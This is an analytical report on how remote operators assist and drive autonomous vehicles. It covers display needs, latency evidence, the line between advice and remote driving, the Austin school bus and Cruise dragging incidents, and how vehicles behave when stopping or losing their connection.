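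A machine can help its operator understand a situation faster by giving the reason for its request. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, Scholtz and colleagues found that operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed. When the vehicle could not specify a cause, they needed 162 seconds, which is a long delay if the vehicle is blocking a lane. The message may not account for the whole difference, because problems that a machine can't identify may also be harder for people.

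If the vehicle stops first, the operator has time to understand the situation. Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles*, argue that a minimal risk condition covers the time between the loss of automated control and the moment when an operator can usefully act. They think an operator is unlikely to understand a collision quickly enough to change anything in its first moments. Motional's practice fits this reasoning, since its vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly when its agents help them.

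### What the operator's screen should show

An operator who checks whether a cabin is empty needs much less information than one who sends a car into the oncoming lane. Endsley's levels of situation awareness can help identify what each decision requires.

| Decision | What the operator needs to see | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question of fact | The reason for the request, a current view of the object, and the ADS's classification and confidence | The operator agrees with a wrong label |
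| Approve a proposed path | The path drawn on the camera picture, approaching traffic, and areas that the sensors can't cover | The operator approves a path that is clear only as far as the picture extends |
| Suggest a different path | The same, plus the vehicle's dimensions and its distance from nearby objects | The path runs through a gap that is too narrow |
| Release a stopped vehicle | Why it stopped, what is close to each side, and whether the doors are shut | The vehicle moves off beside someone who is getting out |
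| Drive remotely | Continuous video, speed, the vehicle's edges, street sound and the current delay | The operator steers for a position that the vehicle has already left |

All five decisions also depend on how old the picture is and how well the link is working. An empty street looks the same whether the image is live or four seconds old, so every view needs to show when the camera recorded it. Waymo tells its operators to escalate when latency is significant, which they can do reliably only if they can see the latency. Software can also protect the vehicle when the operator has not noticed a problem. Tesla's verifies the quality of the connection before it accepts any command.

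The operator should see how confident the ADS is in each label, because people are more likely to accept a label shown without a confidence score. If the screen shows "pedestrian, 55%", the operator has a reason to look again. But labels should never replace the camera image, since the operator's main contribution is to see what the software got wrong. An operator who sees only the ADS's reconstruction of a street, with vehicles as boxes and people as outlines, will miss anything the ADS has missed.

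An operator can judge a proposed path more easily from a line drawn over the road in the camera image than from a description. Shi and colleagues describe a form of remote driving in which the vehicle proposes a path, which the camera image may show, and the operator steers along it by hand. The same display would suit an operator who only approves the path.

Operators can easily forget areas outside the camera view because nothing on the screen represents them. A good display would mark these areas as unobserved, since an operator could take a blank area to be empty. Remote drivers also need to judge where the vehicle's own bodywork is, and a forward camera may not show the front of the vehicle at all. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes a field test of three displays, including a bird's-eye view, in which participants remotely drove a full-size vehicle through an obstacle course.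 They had to park between cones, make a tight turn and stop exactly at a line. The researchers used the stopping task to assess how well participants perceived the front of the vehicle.

Zoox and Motional gave Senator Markey the clearest descriptions of what their staff can see. Zoox's letter describes a tool that lets its operators see what the ADS "sees, hears, and actions it intends to take". Motional's vehicles send its agents some context and a proposed plan. The agents can also access exterior cameras and sensors, but not interior cameras, cabin sensors or cabin audio. This protects passengers' privacy, but agents can't look inside to check whether someone is standing up or trying to get out.

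Neither company mentioned how old the picture is, the ADS's confidence, the state of the link or areas that the sensors can't cover. These were short letters, not technical manuals, so their screens may still show all four. The omissions matter most at Zoox, because a tool that shows what the ADS perceives does not necessarily show what it has missed. Zoox addresses the problem of old pictures by saying that the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but this relies on the vehicle to detect the conflict.

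### The companies' latency figures

Latency delays both the pictures the operator sees and the commands the operator sends. Most of the following figures come from correspondence between the companies and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Each round-trip figure is the sum of the delays in the two directions, which are assumed to be equal except in Motional's case.

| Company | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Round trip | Worst case |
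|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 200–280 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | 300 | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | 500 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | 400 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | 380 | Not given |
| Zoox | Not published | – | 333 |
| Aurora | Not given | – | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | – | Not given |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Waymo's are medians, although Markey's office calls them averages, and May Mobility gave a range that "generally" applies. The office does not state whether the two worst cases are for one direction or both. The companies may also have measured different delays. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) distinguishes the delay between the camera and the operator's screen from the delay between a command and the vehicle's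 physical response. A company that times only the network leaves out part of each delay, including the time needed to compress the video and turn the wheels.

Motional's figures are higher for video than for commands, which is plausible because video contains far more data. In *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of earlier research, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2024) consider late commands more alarming than late video for remote driving. They recommend an average of 50 to 120 milliseconds for data from the vehicle and 20 to 80 milliseconds for commands to it. Motional would meet the recommendation for commands but not for video, although its agents don't drive.

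Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than "network distance", and points out that its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the Philippine centres are slower. Both are partly right, because distance accounts for only a small part of the latency within the United States but for more than half of the Philippine centres' extra 100 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal takes at least 60 milliseconds to cross the roughly 12,000 kilometres between Arizona and the Philippines, and better equipment can't remove that delay.

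### How far the vehicle moves

To convert latency into distance, multiply the vehicle's speed by the round trip:

distance = speed × (latency to the operator + latency back)

With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the round trip takes half a second. At 2 miles an hour, the highest speed at which a Tesla operator may take control, a car moves about 0.4 metres in that time. It moves 2.2 metres at 10 miles an hour, the limit once the operator has control, and 6.7 metres at 30 miles an hour. These distances exclude the operator's reaction time and braking. If the operator takes one second to react at 10 miles an hour, the car travels a total of 6.7 metres before the brakes receive the command. Tesla did not give its latency, so its actual distances could be shorter or longer.

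Steering remotely is a continuous loop in which each correction depends on seeing the effect of the last. If the video arrives late, the driver keeps turning after the car has turned enough, then corrects too far the other way. Waymo compares latency to a blink, which it says lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds. That comparison is not very reassuring for driving, because latency delays everything the driver sees rather than briefly interrupting a current view.

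*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) mentions displays that show the vehicle's predicted position to make the delay visible. A computer can predict that position fairly well from the vehicle's speed and steering angle, but it can't predict a pedestrian's next step in the same way.

Advice does not involve such a loop, because the ADS keeps driving while the operator answers. Parr and colleagues therefore expect this kind of indirect control to tolerate lag better, but say it may be unsuitable when the operator has to react immediately. Most of the delay in advice is the agent's thinking time. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, an extra 100 milliseconds each way makes the answer only 4% later. A cyclist riding at 15 miles an hour covers more than 33 metres in those five seconds, so the ADS has to check the path again before it moves, even on a fast network. Low latency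 also doesn't help an agent who misreads an up-to-date picture, as may have happened in the school-bus case.

### The evidence for a 300-millisecond limit

Markey's office writes that research suggests a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a 2019 simulator experiment with 28 participants, which found that latency impaired driving performance and worsened participants' experience of the task. The office does not say whether the 300 milliseconds is one-way or round-trip, but goes on to discuss the companies' one-way figures. If the limit is one-way, only Motional's video and the worst cases reach it. If it is round-trip, Waymo's American centres also reach it, and Nuro, Motional and Waymo's Philippine centres exceed it.

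Other research supports a similar limit, but the experiments measured different delays. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. They delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay increased, participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. For both measures, the first significant change between neighbouring steps was between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways the researchers associate with greater mental effort.

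The study had ten participants, so the lack of a significant change below 200 milliseconds does not prove that shorter delays are harmless. Chen and colleagues also suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because participants did not slow down significantly more between 400 and 500. This is a strange basis for a safety limit, because their accuracy had already deteriorated by then and the levelling-off may mean they could not compensate any further.

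*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated runs in which a vehicle kept to its lane reliably until the one-way video delay reached somewhere between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Beyond that, the share of completed runs fell sharply, and delaying the commands as well made performance worse. However, the driver was an automatic controller, which could not slow down out of caution the way Chen's participants did. The runs also had constant delay and no traffic. On a real network, the delay varies, which makes it harder for a person to adapt.

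Kamtam and colleagues' review gives a preferred limit of 250 or 300 milliseconds for remote driving. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an industry source for a limit of only 50 milliseconds, beyond which the picture is too old for useful interaction. Such numbers are hard to compare because some experimenters add delay to equipment that already has some. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, added delays of 100 and 300 milliseconds in a simulator with 25 participants. They combined these with two levels of video bitrate, because remote driving depends on the quality of the picture as well as its age. A company could meet a limit that covers only latency by sending a coarser picture, which might let its operators see less.

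A test with a real vehicle shows why any limit on delay should take speed into account. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the delay between a steering command and the vehicle's response reached 750 milliseconds, much of it due to the steering system. The researchers still considered the vehicle safe to operate below 20 kilometres an hour (about 12 miles an hour). Their judgement rests on about 250 seconds of recorded driving, which is not enough for a safety case, but it is consistent with Tesla's decision to cap remote driving at 10 miles an hour.

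The evidence therefore supports treating 300 milliseconds as a warning level for continuous remote steering, with a lower limit at higher speeds, but it is of very little use for setting a limit on remote advice. According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has identified a latency that makes remote assistance dangerous. A limit for advice should probably vary with the decision instead of being a single figure, and it should cover the whole time between the camera recording the scene and the vehicle acting on the answer. An agent's view that a cabin is clean can safely be a minute old, but a judgement that the oncoming lane is empty may be out of date after a second.

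## What a remote operator may decide and when the vehicle may refuse

What operators need to see depends on what they may decide. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry describe the arrangement in terms close to the title of Waymo's blog post about its agents, *Advice, not control*, although Tesla also lets its operators drive as a last resort. But "advice" covers both telling a car that its cabin is empty and drawing the line it should follow into the oncoming lane.

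### From answering a question to driving

An operator's possible powers run from those that leave most of the decision to the ADS to those that leave it almost none:

1. *Answering a question.* The operator supplies a fact, such as whether a row of cones closes the lane, and the ADS works out what to do about it.
2. *Approving a plan.* The ADS works out a manoeuvre and waits for permission.
3. *Proposing a path.* The operator chooses where the vehicle should go, and the ADS decides whether and how to go there.
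4. *Commanding a safe stop.* The operator decides that the vehicle will stop, and the ADS only decides how.
5. *Driving.* The operator steers, brakes and accelerates.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, divide assistance more finely. Their list runs from changes to what the vehicle perceives, through shared path planning and waypoints, to complete trajectories, and covers roughly the first three steps.

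The order shows how much of the decision passes to the operator, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. A needless safe stop usually delays the trip by a few minutes. Answering a question ranks lowest in the order, yet a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading because an operator gave a wrong one-word answer.

The companies' letters to Senator Markey place them on this scale with varying precision.

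| Company | Strongest power it describes | What its ADS may do with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice, of an unspecified kind | Act on it only if it finds a safe way to |
| May Mobility | Approving or suggesting a driving choice | Reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Directing the vehicle to move or stop | Stay put if it detects a risk |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | Override input that could create a risk |
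| Tesla | Driving, as a last resort | Accept commands only within set limits, for example on speed and connection quality |
| Waymo | Proposing a path, or in rare cases prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder | Refuse guidance that it deems unsafe |
| Zoox | Suggesting a path | Decide whether and how to follow it |

Aurora and Nuro could be on any of the first three steps. May Mobility discloses more. Its agents approve or suggest choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", and their approval matters because the vehicle would not otherwise do these things.

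Motional's agents mostly approve plans or suggest paths, but they may also direct the vehicle to move or to stop safely, for example at an emergency scene. Tesla's operators can nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, change its destination and reboot its systems. It is hard to describe any of these as advice. Waymo's agents also sometimes do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

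### Where advice becomes driving

In June 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed a way to separate assistance from driving that disregards what the operator does and considers only how the vehicle processes the input. They divide the vehicle's software into three stages:

- *Sense.* The software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go.
- *Plan.* It chooses a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, finds a path free of collisions and sets the speed along that path.
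- *Act.* A controller follows the plan by operating the steering, throttle and brakes.

If the operator's input enters at the Sense or Plan stage, the ADS is still driving and the operator is assisting. If the input goes directly to the controller or actuators, the operator is driving.

The operator's equipment doesn't determine whether they are assisting the car or driving it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped for something it can't interpret, perhaps a shadow. An operator with a steering wheel and pedals steers as if driving straight over the shadow. If the car's software uses this input only as evidence that the object is harmless, and then plans and drives for itself, the operator has assisted.

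This test solves a problem in J3016, which counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the dynamic driving task. Read literally, that means any agent who identifies a school bus for a waiting car is a remote driver. SAE plainly doesn't intend this, since it treats information and advice as assistance. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by making the Act stage decisive. But nobody can apply their test by watching an operator at work, so a regulator would have to examine the vehicle's software.

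The same operator input can be assistance or remote driving, depending on how the car uses it. Suppose an operator uses a mouse to mark points around a double-parked van, and software at the desk joins them into a line. This is assistance if the car's planner checks the line for obstacles, sets a speed and alters the line where necessary. It is remote driving if the desk software sends the line and a speed straight to the car's controller, even if the car takes the same course.

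In an intermediate case, the planner receives a complete trajectory, including the speed, and only has to check it. Hans and Walter count this as assistance. Shi and colleagues would presumably agree as long as the ADS can still verify, replan or override the input, which they describe as a feature of assistance. The label then depends on whether the planner actually checks the trajectory.

A vehicle may be able to refuse an operator's input even when the operator is driving it remotely rather than advising it. Hans and Walter also describe *shared control*, where a person drives remotely but the vehicle overrides any input that would cause a collision. So a company that says its ADS can reject an operator's input has not shown that its operators only advise.

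An operator's approval that releases a stopped car is harder to classify. The car proposes to pull round an obstacle, the operator clicks to approve, and the car carries out its own plan. Shi and colleagues call this assistance. Under the scheme that has a separate category for remote intervention, releasing a vehicle to continue its trip is an intervention that overrides the ADS. Neither label captures that the car would not have moved without the click, which is the most important fact. The test by Shi and colleagues works well for identifying who is driving, but it does not identify who decided that the car should move, and an operator who only advises on how the car drives can still make that decision.

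Shi and colleagues recognise part of this danger. When an operator tells the ADS that it can drive through an area where it has detected an object, the ADS may ignore the object, which weakens its ability to avoid a collision. They therefore say that the operator must keep watching while the vehicle proceeds, but only if the advice takes it outside its operational design domain. Inside the domain, they assume that the ADS will avoid collisions, so watching is optional.

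They also apply their framework to German law, under which a Level 4 vehicle must be able to enter a minimal risk condition whenever it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. A person called the technical supervisor then decides whether to approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, and may suggest another. The vehicle must still verify the manoeuvre and may refuse one that could endanger somebody.

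In effect, the operator decides whether the vehicle may break a traffic rule, and the vehicle can refuse if doing so would be unsafe. This works for the double-parked van because crossing a solid line is reasonably safe when the oncoming lane is empty, and the vehicle can check that. It works less well when the rule protects people who are not yet in the road.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

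NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from video. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right, and then an agent in Novi replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

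These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not explain why the agent answered "No", how long the agent looked or what the screen showed. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have inferred from the passing cars that the signals were off. The answer is also ambiguous because the prompt combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one but its signals were inactive.

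Under the framework by Shi and colleagues, this was remote assistance, because the agent's answer entered at the Sense stage and the ADS did all the driving. An ordinary city street was presumably within Waymo's operational design domain, so the framework would not have required the agent to watch what the car did next. Waymo's agents normally return to the pool after answering.

Senator Markey had asked Waymo to describe every crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. In its reply, five weeks after the incident, Waymo declined, citing confidentiality. The NTSB published its account of the incident two weeks later.

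### The software fault and the investigations

Waymo's cars had another problem with school buses, which was apparently not its operators' fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a case in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its other side, close to students getting off. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the fault could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then keep going.

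In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, quotes Waymo's explanation that the ADS could decide it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the way. Koopman objects that this does not match the videos, because many of the cars in the series of incidents never visibly stopped. If the car in the January case had this fault, it might have driven on even if the agent had not replied.

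The January incident happened nearly two months after the update. By the end of that month, the Austin school district had counted 23 illegal passes, as Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported. The district had asked Waymo in November to stop operating while school buses were running, and a spokesperson told reporters that Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's defence was that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week and do better than human drivers. It had also met the district in December to review data on the buses' light patterns, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

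On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour" around school buses and had received no citations since March, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

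The absence of citations is encouraging, but a violation can be cited only if somebody records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's reports come mainly from cameras mounted on its buses, while Atlanta depends on people who happen to see a violation. Schools were also on holiday for part of the period. In its statement, Waymo describes how its vehicles behave but does not mention any change to the questions its agents receive or to what the cars do with the answers. The NTSB may address both in its final report, which Koopman expects 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, but its recommendations will not be binding.

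### What the ADS can check

All seven companies describe some safeguard against dangerous input, and most of them say that the ADS can refuse it. Motional, whose wording is the most careful, says that refusal depends on whether the ADS has detected a hazard, such as something blocking the vehicle's route. Waymo wrote that its ADS can refuse any guidance "it deems unsafe", and that the company validates the refusal of unsafe paths before every software release. Zoox went further and promised that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "presents a safety risk", which would be true only if the robotaxi recognised every such risk.

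An ADS can reject advice only if it has some evidence against it. When an operator proposes a path, the ADS has plenty of evidence to judge it by, because it can compare the path with the positions of everything its sensors detect. If a cyclist is about to enter the path, the car waits. This check is strong because it does not depend on the operator, who may have overlooked the cyclist.

When the ADS sends a classification question, its own perception has not settled the matter, so it has much less evidence for rejecting the operator's answer. Hans and Walter describe assistance as a system where the operator's input "merely replaces the perception input" and the rest of the software works as usual. If a vehicle works exactly this way, a wrong answer disables the check. For example, if the operator wrongly answers that there is no school bus with active signals, the software will apply the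 law correctly to that answer and find no requirement to wait.

A collision check would not have helped in Austin either. The car passed the bus without hitting anything, so its path was presumably clear. The law makes drivers wait because a child may step out from in front of the bus, which can happen even if the path is clear when the car sets off.

However, the ADS does have some grounds for treating an answer as uncertain. If it estimated an 80% chance of active signals before it sent the question, it should not treat them as impossible after the agent says "No". If its cameras then detect a stop arm or a child near the bus, that is a reason to stay where it is. Time and place are also evidence, since a large vehicle that stops near a school at 7:55 a.m. is quite likely to be a school bus. Whether Waymo's software used any of this evidence in January is not public.

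The letters also don't give figures for how often an ADS rejects bad advice. Motional wrote that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss, but a company could say the same after a case like Austin, where a car broke the law without nearly hitting anyone. A better test would be to give the ADS deliberately wrong answers in simulations of recorded scenes and publish the share it rejects. The figures should be separate for paths and classifications, because an ADS might reject most wrong paths but very few wrong classifications, and a single average would not show the difference.

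### Guarding against a wrong answer

Since the ADS can't reliably catch a wrong classification, a company has to make wrong answers rarer or rely less on any single answer. Most of the ways to do this take time. The delay does no harm when a school bus is loading, because the car has to wait anyway, but it holds up traffic behind the car when the bus is merely parked with its signals off.

An operator who can reply only "yes" or "no" has to guess when the picture is poor. It is unclear from the NTSB's account whether the agent in Novi had any other choice. If operators had a "can't tell" button, the car could stay where it was and send the request to someone more senior. Motional's agents can already escalate to on-site supervisors. Mutzenich and colleagues collected experiments on how long people take to understand a traffic scene, and these indirectly support allowing the extra time.

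Agents will use the button only if it does not count against them. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. The threat of suspension encourages an unsure agent to say so, but being timed encourages a quick guess. A company would have to record honest uncertainty separately from slow work, and watch for agents who press the button whenever a question is difficult, because each request takes up a second person's time.

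*Stronger evidence for "go" than for "stay".* The two possible mistakes in Austin were very unequal. Let *p* be the probability that the bus is loading. Going is the better choice only if the expected harm of going is less than the expected cost of staying:

*p* × (harm of passing a loading bus) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of waiting needlessly)

Suppose that passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if the probability that the bus is loading is below about 0.1%. Suppose also that the ADS initially puts this probability at 50% and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. One "No" lowers the probability to 1%, which is still ten times too high. If the ADS started at 90%, one "No" would lower it only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a car could reasonably stay put after a "No" from a very reliable agent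 if the ADS combined the answer with its own evidence.

The same principle applies when nobody is assisting. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary on a car enthusiasts' site, describes a crash in May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped for an officer, then lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic and rolled forward into another vehicle. If that summary is accurate, the car treated losing sight of the signal to stop as permission to go. A stricter rule would have kept it waiting for a signal to proceed, but might have left it there after the officer had gone.

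In the example that began at 50%, a "No" from a second agent would reduce the probability to about 0.01%, well below the limit. But this assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they look at the same picture, because glare that hides the stop arm from one agent also hides it from the other. If the second agent repeats half of the first agent's mistakes for reasons like this, the probability after both answers is about 0.5%, and the car should still wait.

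The second agent therefore needs different evidence, such as another camera or a replay of the car's approach to the bus. If both agents work at the same time, the car waits only for the slower one. The extra staffing is a bigger burden than the delay, so a company would probably reserve second opinions for answers that permit something dangerous. In the school-bus case, a second agent doesn't need to confirm a "yes", because a "yes" keeps the car where it is.

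*Neutral wording.* The Austin prompt combined two questions, which is a more plausible weakness than its leading wording. A question that begins "is this a school bus" suggests the answer yes, but the agent mistakenly answered no. The prompt could instead ask what the vehicle is showing and offer choices such as flashing red lights, a stop arm, both, neither or "can't see". The ADS could then compare each part of the answer with what it has detected. If the agent chose "neither" but the cameras had picked up something like a stop arm, the ADS could identify the contradiction and send the request to someone else. More choices take longer to read, but probably only by a second or two.

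Operators can check a label better if they know the ADS's confidence in it, but once they have seen "school bus, 80%", their judgment is no longer independent. One compromise is to collect the operator's answer first, then show the label and let the operator reconsider if the two disagree.

*Checks on the age of an answer.* A bus driver can switch on the red lights just after the camera takes its picture, so an operator's "No" can match the picture but already be out of date. Each answer should carry the time of its picture, and the car should discard the answer if it is too old or the scene has changed. May Mobility's system already blocks expired commands, though the company presents this as protection against intruders. But with a short time limit, a slow connection could make the car repeatedly discard answers and resend the same question.

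Checking the picture's age would probably not have prevented the Austin incident. According to the NTSB, the bus was already showing its signals when the car stopped, so the picture should have shown them too. Better remedies for that mistake would be to ask about each signal separately, let the agent answer "can't tell", and require more than one word before the car moves. A company would still have to test these changes on its own agents, since people may look less carefully when they know a colleague will check their answer.

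All of this assumes that a stationary car is harmless, which depends on where it has stopped. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way. Staying put was dangerous there, and every extra check before moving would have lengthened the delay. The standard of evidence for moving should therefore be lower when the car is blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on a railway crossing, and the ADS or the operator must be able to recognise these situations. A more general limitation of remote assistance, according to Hans and Walter, is that the vehicle usually has to stop before anyone can help it, whereas a remote driver could take over while it is moving. Hans works for Vay, a remote driving company,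 but the ambulance incident shows that the limitation is real.

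## Stopping, lost connections and taking over

Sometimes a vehicle gets no answer because the mobile network fails, an operations centre loses power or every operator is busy. This is more serious when a person is driving the vehicle remotely, because something on board has to take over at once. An ADS that was only receiving remote advice can carry on driving.

### What a vehicle does when the link fails

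The vehicle first has to detect that the connection is lost. Engineers commonly have the vehicle and the remote station exchange short messages many times a second, so that either can treat a run of missing messages as a broken link. It is hard to choose how long a gap to tolerate, because too long a limit leaves a remotely driven car following an old command, while too short a limit makes it stop for every brief dip in the signal.

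A connection can also get worse without failing. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proposals for this situation. One would slow a remotely driven car as the network weakens and plan routes only through areas with good coverage. Another would keep a "free corridor" in front of the car, long enough for it to brake to a stop without hitting anything if the connection dropped.

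A vehicle that loses its connection has to choose where to stop. Interiano wrote that if nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In their letters to Senator Markey, Waymo and Zoox also described pulling over, and Waymo added that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Nuro said only that its vehicles would reach a "safe state". Markey had asked all seven companies for their plans for a failed connection, but May Mobility withheld its plans as confidential and Tesla did not answer the question.

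Motional also wrote that its cars can operate safely with degraded communications, and that it stops them partly so that its staff can keep track of the fleet. Stopping is a reasonable precaution, because without a link nobody at the company can help a passenger or answer a police officer.

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but it is harder because the vehicle must locate itself, find a gap and steer into it. Stopping in the lane needs little more than brakes, so a badly impaired vehicle may have no alternative. The main danger of stopping in the lane is being hit from behind. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car following. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the second driver reacted, and found a high probability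 of a rear-end collision even when the first car braked no harder than a person would. Brettin and colleagues quote a British Standards Institution guide that describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

After stopping, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights and waits. If the fault is at the operations centre, another centre can take over, and Waymo and Zoox both have this arrangement. If the fault is in the vehicle or the local network, the company may have to send someone. Motional keeps field staff nearby for this, but a stopped car can block a lane for a long time before anyone arrives.

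### Where a stopped vehicle does harm

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that a minimal risk condition reduces the chance of a collision but doesn't keep the vehicle out of other people's way. They list 11 incidents from news reports, public hearings and city documents. In San Francisco, robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked buses and trams. In Austin, several Waymo cars pulled over in severe weather, as intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

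Several vehicles can also stop close together at the same time, as about ten robotaxis did in 2023 in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. Other drivers can go round one stopped car, but ten can block traffic through a neighbourhood. A shared cause, such as the city's later power outage, can stop many more.

The list can't show how often stops cause trouble, as Tandon and colleagues acknowledge, because the sample is small and cities and companies don't report incidents in the same way. Its heading is "AV stopping incidents", but one entry is a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine, and in others the vehicle's mistake was to move, for example by driving through an emergency scene or away from police officers.

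These incidents need different remedies. A company can prevent some bad stops by marking fire stations, ramps and tram tracks as places where its cars should not wait. But if a car stops somewhere harmless and an ambulance then needs the space, the car has to respond to a request to move or let somebody move it.

*When Stopping Fails* also attributes the harm in the best-known robotaxi crash to a "sudden stop", but the timeline of that crash shows that the car did further harm because it moved again after stopping.

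### Moving off after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
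|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour and registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connected and saw the car already pulling over |
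| 5.8 | The car registered the wheel slip as a fault and began to slow down |
| 8.8 | It came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The investigators found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense. The software was designed to pull over, out of the travel lane, after a side impact, and it had misclassified the frontal impact as one. It had also lost track of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Without that error, it might not have moved at all. It could have travelled up to 100 feet if the wheel slip had not cut the manoeuvre short.

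The car requested remote help but started moving without waiting for a reply, after being stationary for a twentieth of a second. Waymo's median latency from car to operator is three times as long, so even an operator who answered instantly could not have stopped the car from moving.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) proposes that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote confirmation before moving. That would probably have worked here, because the remote operators knew that a pedestrian had been hit, a fact the car had lost. They reported seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Their images may not have shown where she was afterwards, but what they had seen was reason enough to keep the car still.

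Had the car waited, it would have blocked a lane. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover because the public and the city had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic, although the investigators' report does not give a reason. If he is right, a measure meant to prevent harmful stops contributed to a much worse injury.

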